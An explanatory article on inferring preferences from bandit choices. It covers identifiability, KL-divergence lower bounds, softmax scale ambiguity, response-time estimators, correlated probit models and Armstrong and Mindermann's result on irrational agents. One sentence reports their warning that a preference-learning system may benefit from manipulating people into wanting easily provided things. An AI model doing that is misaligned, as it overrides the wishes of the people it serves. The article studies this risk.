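# Inferring Preferences from Bandit Choices: Lower Bounds and Identifiability

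## Seeing a person's choices but not their rewards

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", in which each choice yields a random reward from that arm only. In the reverse problem, inferring preferences from bandit choices, an observer watches which arms a person picks, usually without seeing the rewards, and tries to infer how much the person values each arm. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like. The user tries several genres before settling on thrillers, and the recommender has a record of what they watched but not of how much they enjoyed it.

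The bandit problem is much older than its reverse. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, William R. Thompson introduced it in 1933 because he was concerned about patients in medical trials that kept assigning treatments blindly even when one drug was visibly doing better. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied mice in a T-shaped maze and then people using a two-lever machine similar to the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

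### Two arms and a million choices

Suppose a person chooses between two arms, A and B, one million times. This number is the horizon, T. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.4, and otherwise the reward is 0, so their mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so A has a gap of 0 and B has a gap of 0.2.

Regret is the expected reward that the person loses by not always choosing the best arm. It equals the sum, over the arms, of each gap times the expected number of times the person chooses that arm:

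regret = Σ Δᵢ · E[nᵢ]

Here the regret is 0.2 times the expected number of times the person chooses B. Someone who tosses a fair coin every time picks B about 500,000 times and has a regret of 100,000. Someone who tries B a thousand times and otherwise stays with A has a regret of 200. A low-regret (or "no-regret") learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

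The person starts without knowing that the reward probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a few tries are not enough to show reliably which arm is better. After five tries of each arm, B has given more rewards than A with probability 0.17, and the two are tied with probability 0.20. A sensible learner therefore keeps returning for a while to the arm that looks worse, and this exploration increases regret.

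After t choices, the person has seen both arms and rewards (a₁, r₁, …, aₜ, rₜ), while the observer has seen only the arms (a₁, …, aₜ). In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) describe the person by a strategy that maps past choices and rewards to probabilities for the next choice. They call the task of recovering the reward parameters from the choices alone the inverse bandit problem. Because the strategy responds to rewards, the choices are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the probability of choosing arm A may be quite different at the thousandth choice than at the tenth.

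An observer who saw the rewards could easily estimate B's mean reward, since averaging a thousand rewards from B gives a standard error of about 0.015. Without the rewards, the observer still knows exactly how often the person chose B, but can learn about the rewards only from how they affected the person's choices.

### Four things an observer may want to know

The best arm is the easiest thing to infer. If the person has learned well, most of the million choices are A, so the observer can identify it by counting. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that counts are enough to rank the arms but not to determine their values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding more than the best arm when all the observer knows about the learner is that their regret is low.

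A ranking is not enough to predict some choices. Suppose a customer prefers A to B, and a shop offers B at a discount worth 0.1 to them. The customer should switch to B if the gap in mean reward is 0.05 but not if it is 0.2, so the observer needs to know the gap. Most of the theory of inverse bandits concerns these gaps or the mean rewards themselves, which is nearly the same thing.

The decision-maker's beliefs about the gaps can be wrong, so inferring them is a separate problem from inferring the gaps themselves. A purely greedy learner, for example, tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A's first payoff is 0 and B's is 1. A's average then stays at 0 and B's can never fall to 0, so the learner chooses B for the rest of the million rounds. An observer who concludes from these choices that B is better has correctly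 identified the learner's belief, but A pays more on average.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study whether an observer can infer a learner's beliefs about rewards. In their example, someone watches a friend play casino slot machines and tries to infer what the friend currently thinks each machine pays. In their view, these beliefs are the only reward-related quantities that actions can reveal unless the observer has further information. If the learner keeps exploring, its beliefs get closer to the true rewards over time. After 100 tries of B, the learner's own average is typically off by about 0.05, and after 10,000 tries by about 0.005. An observer who uses these beliefs to estimate the true gap will have this error even if they infer the beliefs perfectly.

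Psychologists often want to infer the parameters of the decision rule instead, which maps what the person has experienced to the probability of each choice. Two common parameters are the learning rate λ, which sets how far the latest reward moves the person's estimate of an arm, and the temperature τ of softmax choice, a rule in which the odds of picking the better of two arms are exp(Δ/τ). A high temperature means erratic choice. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) is part of this research and notes that inverse problems for bandits have had far less attention than the design of good bandit algorithms. It credits only one earlier work with addressing the inverse problem directly, and that work is neither Chan's nor Guo's, so the research on parameters and the research on rewards seem to have developed with little contact. Yet parameters and rewards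 are hard to infer separately, because a person who keeps switching arms may see little difference between them, or may have a clear favourite and choose erratically.

### Identifiability and slow learning

Some quantities are hard to estimate and others are impossible to estimate, and the theory keeps the two apart with the notion of identifiability. Write P(θ) for the probability distribution of everything the observer sees when the unknown parameter has the value θ. The parameter is identifiable if

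P(θ) = P(θ′) only when θ = θ′,

that is, if different values always give different distributions of the observed data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, put it as the question of whether infinite, exhaustive samples from a model would allow someone to recover its parameters. They stress that this is a property of the model that generates the data, whatever algorithm the observer then applies.

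A person who knows that A is better and always chooses it will make the same choices whether B's reward is 0.4 or 0.1. The gap between A's and B's rewards is therefore not identifiable from those choices, and no amount of data or computation can reveal it. By contrast, if someone picks A independently each time with a probability of either 0.60 or 0.61, that probability is identifiable but takes many choices to learn. After 100 choices, the observed share of A has a standard error of 0.05, five times the difference between the two probabilities. After a million choices, the standard error is 0.0005, so the two probabilities are twenty standard errors apart.

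Identifiability is necessary for inferring a learner's mean rewards from one long record of choices, but it does not guarantee that this is possible. It is defined in terms of the distribution of the record, and one person supplies only one record. The greedy learner eventually settles on one arm for good, and the chance of ending on A or B depends on the mean rewards. An observer could therefore learn something about those means by watching thousands of greedy learners and counting how many ended on each arm. Watching just one for a million rounds would show a few early switches followed by a long constant run, and further rounds would add almost no information.

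### Measuring what the data reveal

To say how slow "slow" is, the theory uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data from one distribution P can be told from data from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over data drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. If an arm pays with probability 0.6 and the alternative hypothesis is 0.4, the divergence for one payoff, using natural logarithms, is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081. Divergences add up over independent observations, so a hundred payoffs give 8.1, which corresponds to typical odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the true probability. If a person picks A with probability 0.60 and the alternative is 0.61, each choice adds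 only 0.00021, so an observer needs about 38,700 choices to reach 8.1.

The order of P and Q matters. If Q rules out something that P can produce, the divergence is infinite. For example, a single choice of B refutes the hypothesis that the person always chooses A, but no number of A's can refute the hypothesis that they nearly always choose A.

Proofs of lower bounds rely on this measure. A lower bound is an error or sample size that no inference method can beat under the stated assumptions. The usual way to prove one is to construct two worlds with different answers and a small divergence between their data.

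Mutual information answers a related question, how many bits one random quantity reveals about another. With H for entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity measured in bits,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the uncertainty about X minus what remains of it, on average, after seeing Y. Suppose an observer knows that one arm pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but not which is which, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty. A single payoff from A, whether it turns out to be 1 or 0, moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.971 bits. The payoff therefore carries 0.029 bits about which arm is best.

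Now suppose the observer sees only the next choice. If the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, staying after a 1 and switching after a 0, the choice reveals the payoff exactly and so carries all 0.029 bits. If the person follows that rule nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the chance that they stay with A is 0.58 when A is the better arm and 0.42 when it is not. The choice then carries 0.019 bits, a third less.

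This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which in words says that nothing one does to data can make them more informative about their source. In symbols, if X affects Z only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) and I(X; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z).

To prove this, we can split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways, as I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y) and as I(X; Z) + I(X; Y|Z). The term I(X; Z|Y) is zero because Z gives no further information about X once Y is known, and I(X; Y|Z) cannot be negative. This gives the first inequality, and exchanging X and Z gives the second.

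For bandits, X is the mean rewards (or the identity of the best arm), Y is the person's experience of arms and payoffs, and Z is the sequence of choices. Any limit on what a statistician can infer about X from Y therefore also applies to an observer who sees only the choices. This is why the amount of exploration sets a lower bound on the observer's error, as Guo and colleagues prove. Chan and colleagues combine the inequality with Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate based on how much information is missing. Both arguments require Y to include everything relevant that the person knows. If the person has also read reviews of the two arms, the choices can carry information that the payoffs don't, so Y must include the reviews.

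### Why only gaps are within reach

Adding 10 to every payoff of both arms raises each arm's average by 10 but leaves the difference between the averages, Δ, unchanged. A learner who follows an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the arm with the highest estimated mean plus a bonus for uncertainty. Both totals rise by 10, so the learner picks the same arm. Under softmax choice, the odds depend on Δ/τ, where τ is the temperature, so they don't change either. Regret is a sum of gaps, so it also stays the same. Even a million choices would look the same with or without the added 10, so the level of the rewards is not identifiable from them.

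Guo and colleagues treat this invariance as a feature of any natural learner. To make the mean rewards possible to estimate, they assume the observer knows the best arm's mean, but not which arm it belongs to. They note that one could equally well drop this assumption and estimate the gaps between the means instead. For the two arms above, the only unknown is then the gap, 0.2. A subscriber who finds every film dull and one who loves them all will choose alike if their gaps are the same. An option whose value the observer already knows would fix the scale.

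The ambiguity is mild compared with that in inverse reinforcement learning, the wider field that infers rewards from behaviour in settings where actions also change a person's situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in those settings leaves a function undetermined, with one free number for each situation. A bandit has only one situation, so the function is a single constant.

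The invariance is not quite exact for people who start with expectations about the rewards. In the Bayesian learner of Petriconi and colleagues, the estimate of an arm combines the observed payoffs with a prior guess that does not change when the payoffs do. If the guess weighs as much as one observation, adding 1 to every payoff raises the estimate of an arm tried nine times by 0.9 and that of an arm tried once by 0.5. The believed gap changes by 0.4, twice the real gap in the example, and the next choice may well change with it. The effect shrinks as both arms are tried more often, but it persists for someone who judges each payoff against a fixed standard of "good enough", since higher payoffs make them content with either arm. In principle, an observer can learn something about the level of the rewards from such a person's choices, but only if the observer knows the prior or the standard.

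### Learning as a source of evidence

Early work on inferring rewards mostly assumed a demonstrator who had finished learning and behaved optimally. This assumption is especially limiting in a bandit, where optimal behaviour means choosing the same arm every time. An observer can infer that the other arms are worse, but not by how much. Russell (1998), who introduced the problem to artificial intelligence in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, had already asked there whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

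Choices alone may give evidence about the size of the gap between two arms, because a learner gives up on a very bad arm sooner than on a slightly inferior one. Under standard exploration rules, the number of times a learner tries an inferior arm grows in proportion to log T/Δ², where T is the total number of choices and Δ is the gap. With a million choices, that expression is about 345 for a gap of 0.2 and about 1,380 for a gap of 0.1. An observer who sees the person try B four times as often has some evidence that B is only half as far behind, provided that the person's tries depend on the payoffs in this way. Someone who had decided in advance to try B exactly 345 times would produce the same count at either gap.

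## When the person already knows the options

While the decision-maker is still learning, their choices provide evidence about the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. Once they know every arm's mean reward, like a viewer who already knows which genres they enjoy, their choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An observer can then learn only the probability that each arm is chosen. How much those probabilities reveal about the rewards depends on the decision rule.

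### Always or nearly always choosing the best arm

If the person always picks the best of K arms, the record of their choices is one arm repeated, so only K records are possible. The record's entropy is therefore at most log₂ K bits, and the choices cannot reveal more than that about the rewards, however long the observer watches. With eight arms, the limit is 3 bits.

An observer with prior expectations can still use those bits to guess the gaps. If the observer initially thinks every mean reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, seeing the person choose A from eight arms raises A's expected mean from 0.50 to 0.89 and lowers each of the others to 0.44. But this guess comes mostly from the prior, and watching more choices does not make it more precise.

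Occasional mistakes do not reveal the gaps between the arms' mean rewards if large mistakes are as likely as small ones. Suppose the person picks the best arm with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other arms uniformly at random. With four arms and an ε of 0.1, the best arm gets 90% of the choices and each of the others gets 3.3%. These percentages depend only on ε and on which arm is best. Mean rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 therefore produce the same distribution of choices as 0.6, 0.59, 0.1 and 0. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero, so the gaps are not identifiable.

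The best arm and the error rate are identifiable if the person picks the best arm more often than any other. Otherwise, with two arms, someone who errs 60% of the time can't be distinguished from someone who prefers the other arm and errs 40% of the time. It takes few choices to identify the best arm. With two arms and an error rate ε of 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.76 per choice, so five choices typically give odds of several thousand to one. Estimating the error rate takes more choices, with a standard error of 0.003 after 10,000.

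### Softmax choice and the missing scale

Under softmax choice, mistakes become rarer as they become more costly, so their frequency carries information about the gaps. If the arms have mean rewards μ₁, …, μ_K, the person picks arm i with probability

P(i) = exp(μᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ/τ).

With two arms this is also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing one arm's probability by another's and taking logarithms gives

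log [P(i)/P(j)] = (μᵢ − μⱼ)/τ.

An observer who knows the choice probabilities can use this equation to calculate every gap divided by the temperature, so these ratios are identifiable. Nothing more can be identified, because the ratios determine all the probabilities. If every reward and the temperature double, the ratios stay the same, and so does the distribution of choices. Someone with a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1 picks the better arm 88% of the time, and so does someone with a gap of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.2.

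The observer can still compare the gaps between one person's rewards for different arms. If the person picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and 2, so C is twice as far behind A as B is. The observer can also predict the same person's future choices among these arms, as long as the temperature stays the same. The missing scale matters when the observer compares two people, or when something changes the rewards by a known amount, as the shop's discount does.

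That discount can also supply the scale. B at full price and B with a discount worth 0.1 are two arms with a known reward difference. Suppose the person picks A over full-price B 88% of the time, for log-odds of 2, and A over discounted B 73% of the time, for log-odds of 1. The discount changes the log-odds by 1, so 0.1/τ = 1 and the temperature τ is 0.1. The gap between A and full-price B is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With 1,000 choices of each kind, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.017. The calculation assumes that the temperature is the same in both comparisons and that softmax is the right decision rule. If the person were still learning, the observer would also have to estimate the learning rate.

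### Why strong preferences take so many choices

Write x for Δ/τ and p for the probability of picking the better of two arms, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The Fisher information measures how much one choice contributes to an estimate of x. To derive it, code the choice as c = 1 for the better arm and c = 0 for the other. The log-likelihood of the choice is

c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p).

The slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood simplifies to c − p. The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative, which is p(1 − p). By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of x from n choices can have a standard error below

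1 / √(n · p(1 − p)),

and the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches this as n grows.

When x is 1, p is 0.731 and the information per choice is 0.197, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 100/0.197, or about 510 choices. When x is 5, p is 0.9933, the information per choice drops to 0.0066, and the same standard error requires about 15,000 choices. The person makes a mistake only about once in 150 choices, and the mistakes are what distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. In a run of 100 choices, the chance of no mistakes is 51% when x is 5 and 91% when x is 7. A run without mistakes gives an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate.

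A common remedy is to replace an observed share of 100% with 1 − 1/(2n). For 100 unanimous choices, that gives 99.5% and an estimate of 5.3 for x. However, this estimate depends only on the number of choices, since 1,000 unanimous choices would give 7.6.

Strong preferences are the hardest to measure to within a fixed amount, such as 0.1. Measuring x to within 10% of its value is also hard when the preference is very weak. This level of accuracy takes about 40,000 choices when x is 0.1, 510 when x is 1 and 600 when x is 5. The easiest value to measure is about 2.4, which takes about 230 choices.

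### What response times add

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that response times often correlate with the utility differences that models infer from choices alone, although it describes the relationship as complex. If the correlation holds, an observer who records response times can learn about the strength of a person's preference even when the person chooses the same option every time.

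The EZ diffusion model, a simplified version of a standard model in psychology, describes both the choice and the time it takes. A person deciding between A and B accumulates evidence, starting from zero. After t seconds of deliberation the evidence is

Δ·t + B(t),

where Δ is the difference in value between A and B, and B(t) is random noise with mean 0 and variance t. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at b and chooses B when it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher barrier. The time on the stopwatch also includes a fixed "non-decision time", during which the person takes in the options.

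The model gives the probability of choosing A and the average decision time as

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bΔ)) and E[t] = (b/Δ) · tanh(bΔ).

The first formula is softmax with a temperature of 1/(2b), so caution has the same effect on choices as a low temperature. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry when the observer ignores response times.

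A short argument turns the model into an estimator. Code a choice of A as c = 1 and a choice of B as c = −1. At the moment of decision, the evidence equals b·c. The noise averages out to zero, so the expected evidence at that moment is also Δ times the expected decision time. Setting the two equal gives

E[c] / E[t] = Δ/b.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), Li and colleagues use this relation to estimate preferences. For a single pair of options, A and B, they code each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, add these up, and divide by the total decision time. Ten choices of A in 4 seconds give an estimate of 2.5, while ten choices of A in 10 seconds give 1. A method that used only the choices would treat these two records the same. For larger sets of options, they describe each option by its features, assume that its value is a weighted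 sum of them, and fit the weights to the ratios by linear regression.

Decision times help most when the preference is strong, because choices then carry little information. In the proof by Li and colleagues, an observer with both choices and times gets information about Δ equal to E[t], the average decision time, from each decision. Choices alone provide b² times the variance of c, which falls towards zero exponentially as the preference gets stronger. The average decision time also falls, but only in proportion to 1/Δ. The table shows how many decisions each approach needs, by these formulas, to measure a preference with a standard error of 0.1 in Δ/τ.

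| Δ/τ | Probability of choosing the better arm | Decisions needed, choices only | Decisions needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 510 | 430 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 950 | 530 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2,200 | 660 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 110,000 | 1,400 |

If the barrier is known, the precision of the estimate of Δ depends only on the total time the person has spent deliberating. Watching the evidence accumulate in the person's mind would not improve the estimate, because the start, end and duration of the process already contain all its information about Δ.

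Response times also help separate caution from strength of preference. A person with a Δ of 1 and a barrier of 1 and a person with a Δ of 0.5 and a barrier of 2 both choose A 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. The observer can get 2bΔ from choices alone and Δ/b from choices and times together, then multiply the two to get 2Δ² and solve for Δ.

This solves the problem of the missing scale only if we assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If Δ, the barrier and the standard deviation of the noise all double, the choices and times stay the same. An observer who won't assume a noise level still needs something like the discount.

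Li and colleagues tested their estimator in a task where an algorithm selects pairs of options to show a person and must identify the person's favourite within a time budget. They used three existing datasets, in which 42 people chose between food gambles, 31 people accepted or rejected snacks against a fixed reference snack, and 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant's data and simulated new choices and response times from the fitted model.

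On all three datasets, the algorithm named the wrong favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. A choice-only version that concentrated on close pairs did worse than both, although choices between close pairs carry the most information. People take longest over close pairs, and the algorithm does not know in advance which pairs are close. Failing to subtract the non-decision time made little difference, even though that time averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds across the datasets. Because the simulated people follow the model that the estimator assumes, these results show how much response times help if the model is right, not whether real people behave this way.

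Some evidence comes from real choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a payment of 10 after a delay of up to a year, to test whether the participants' average preferences can be recovered from pooled, anonymous decisions. The benchmark averages came from each participant's choices alone, so they did not presuppose the diffusion model. The researchers concluded that response times retain information that choices lose, even when the diffusion model is only approximately true. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also studies choices between earlier and later payments and finds that using response times affects the estimates of economically relevant parameters. It adds that researchers can recover response times from the time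 stamps in many experiments that were not designed to study them.

Outside the laboratory, a slow choice may just mean that the person was interrupted. Li and colleagues note this limitation of crowdsourced data, where participants' attention varies, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

### Tastes that go together

A single softmax rule fitted to the pooled choices of many people can understate their average preference. Suppose half of a population is indifferent between A and B, with log-odds of 0, and the other half strongly prefers A, with log-odds of 4. The average log-odds is 2, but the pooled share of A is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The single rule would also miss any tendency for people who like one option to like another. Recommenders depend on such correlations to infer from one film what else a viewer might enjoy.

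A random utility model treats each chooser as a random draw from a population. The chooser has a utility for every option and picks the available option with the highest utility. Softmax is the special case in which the random parts of the utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. Under softmax, adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. In the correlated probit model, the utilities instead follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ, so they can rise and fall together.

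Suppose two populations both split evenly on every pair drawn from a thriller, its sequel and a comedy, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish them. In the first population, people's utilities for the three films are independent, and each film gets a third of the choices when people choose from all three. In the second, anyone who likes the thriller likes the sequel almost exactly as much, so the comedy gets half of those choices and the other two films get about a quarter each.

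Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise choices cannot identify the means and covariances of the utilities of three or more options. For any such means and covariances, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pair, even after the observer fixes the level and scale of the utilities by convention, as any observer of choices must. Counting parameters suggests why, since with n options the model has n − 2 more free parameters than there are pairs. With three options, it has four free parameters but only three pairwise probabilities to determine them.

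They also prove that best-of-three choices are sufficient. The idea is easiest to see when all the average utilities are equal. Draw a triangle with one corner for each option, and let the length of each side be the standard deviation of the difference between two utilities. If the angle at an option's corner is φ degrees, the share of people who choose it from the three is

1/2 − φ/360.

Independent utilities with equal variances give an equilateral triangle, with angles of 60° and shares of one third. The side between the thriller and its sequel is very short, so the angle at the comedy's corner is near zero and the comedy's share is near one half. The three shares determine the three angles, which fix the triangle's shape but not its size. With more options, neighbouring triangles have sides in common, so choosing the size of one sets the size of all the others. When the average utilities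 differ, the pairwise probabilities give the number of standard deviations between each pair of means. The proof then shows that the three-way probabilities still determine the angles.

Estimating every covariance among n options to within ε requires a number of three-way observations roughly proportional to n²/ε². Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing two populations whose covariances differ by at least ε but whose choices are hard to tell apart. If some pair of options appears together too rarely, any estimator will be off by at least ε/4 on one of the two populations with probability δ. For 100 films, an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 1%, every pair must appear together more than 460 times, which takes roughly 760,000 three-way observations.

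Their own method matches the bound's dependence on n and ε, apart from logarithmic factors. But its guarantee also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Since three options have six possible orderings, γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows how the required sample grows, but not how many observations a study should collect. Strong preferences are again a problem, because they make some orderings very rare.

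Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well models could predict a user's choice between two options from the user's ranking of four others. In a simulated population with equal average utilities and strong correlations, the probit model was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when trained on pairs. The difference was smaller on real ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi. For Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings, accuracy was 61% with best-of-three training and 56% with pairs, but softmax also reached 61%. The researchers attribute the modest gain over softmax to strong average preferences in these datasets, which leave less for correlations to explain.

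Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Under the softmax model, the best two kinds of sushi to offer a group were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The probit model trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals especially to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group found their favourite on the menu with sea urchin.

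## When the person's decision rule is unknown

If someone chooses by softmax and picks arm A over arm B 80% of the time, arm A's mean reward is higher than arm B's by ln 4, or about 1.39, times the temperature. An observer who doesn't know whether the person is trying to pick the better arm can't even tell which arm is better.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this second situation. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. For someone who already knows the arms, it is simply their decision rule, D. A pair (D, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if

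D(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable decision rule. The one-line proof is to choose a rule that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data does not help. This problem is worse than not knowing the level and scale of the rewards, because the options can still be ranked without those.

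### Three explanations of an 80% preference

The person who picks A 80% of the time may be rational apart from some noise, and prefer A by 1.39 times the temperature. They may be anti-rational, with a rule that favours worse options as strongly as softmax favours better ones, in which case B is better by the same amount. Or they may ignore the rewards and pick A 80% of the time out of habit, in which case the gap between A and B could be anything, including zero. All three explanations give the same distribution of choices, so the KL divergence between any two is zero.

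Armstrong and Mindermann's versions of these explanations are more extreme. They work with deterministic behaviour, but note that their set-up can imitate random choice. For example, the person could consult a hidden number between 0 and 1 before each choice and pick A if it is below 0.8 and B otherwise. In the rational version, the person maximises a reward that pays 1 for A when the number is below 0.8 and 1 for B otherwise, so they always get what they want. In the anti-rational version, the person minimises the negative of this reward. In the indifferent version, every reward is zero.

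Further experiments don't show which explanation is right. Suppose a shop discounts B and the person then chooses B more often. The anti-rational explanation still fits if the person would rather pay more. Most observers would dismiss this possibility, but only by assuming something about what the person wants.

An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Suppose it must pick one of two arms for the person, and each arm's mean reward lies between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. The assistant can limit its expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and favouring either arm makes the worst case larger. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

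### Why simplicity does not pick out the true explanation

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Under the corresponding prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight.

Their argument starts from the fact that any compatible pair already contains the behaviour, because applying the decision rule to the reward function produces it. The instruction to do so is short, so

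K(π) ≤ K(D, R) + a small constant.

It is also easy to build the three extreme explanations from a program for π. For the indifferent one, the program attaches the instruction "do this whatever the reward" and sets the reward to zero. For the rational one, it defines a reward of 1 for whatever π does, and adds a rule that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational one takes two additional minus signs. For each of these contrived pairs,

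K(contrived pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, the two inequalities imply that the contrived pairs are at most a few bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language in which the operations above can be written in short code.

The argument also depends on their conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They point out that an accurate account of someone's rationality has to specify the size of every bias. In one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants differed over which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds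 after hearing an argument. A judgement about someone's biases therefore contains information that their behaviour does not. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

If this premise is right and the true pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a contrived one, the true pair's prior weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. Both pairs predict the same choices, so no data can change this ratio. But the premise is much less convincing for a problem as small as a two-armed bandit. "Softmax with a gap of 1.39 temperatures" is hardly longer than "A with probability 0.8", so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

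The argument from reversing the true pair does not depend on the conjecture. Let −D be the rule that applies D to the negative of the reward it is given. If (D, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−D, −R), and the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants the opposite.

Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is the one-character program "0". Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and add that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. But designing a language to favour the true pair requires already knowing that pair.

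Another objection is that some contrived explanations are short but slow. In the rational version, a program has to simulate the person once for every available action to find the action with the highest reward, so a measure that counts running time would penalise this version. The indifferent version avoids this penalty because it simulates the person only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the other two versions can avoid it if the decision rule can inspect the program that computes the reward.

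Some people have suggested requiring the decision rule and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three extreme explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the person is indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

### What an observer has to assume

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions "normative" and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

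Fairly weak assumptions are enough to identify the better of two arms. The person must treat the arms alike except for their rewards, which excludes habit, and must choose better arms more often than worse ones, which excludes anti-rationality. Under these assumptions, if the person chooses arm A 80% of the time, A is better. To estimate how much better, the observer still needs a specific decision rule, such as softmax or the known exploration rules that Guo and colleagues study.

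Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help too. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This only works if the observer knows what the quantities in her reasoning stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

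The assumptions matter even more when the observer can influence the choices. If a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the purchase is consistent both with their wanting the product and with the advertisement having overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that is uncertain which explanation is right may benefit from manipulating people into wanting things that are easy to provide.

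### Decisions under uncertainty

The structure of some decisions makes the necessary assumptions more plausible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses inverse decision theory, in which an observer uses a person's series of yes-or-no decisions to infer how that person weighs two kinds of error. Its main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

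Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, given their symptoms and test results. Treating a patient who isn't having one costs c, and failing to treat a patient who is costs 1 − c. The expected cost of treating is c(1 − q) and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q. Treatment is therefore better by

(1 − c)q − c(1 − q) = q − c,

and the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has a c of 0.1 and treats anyone whose risk is 10% or more.

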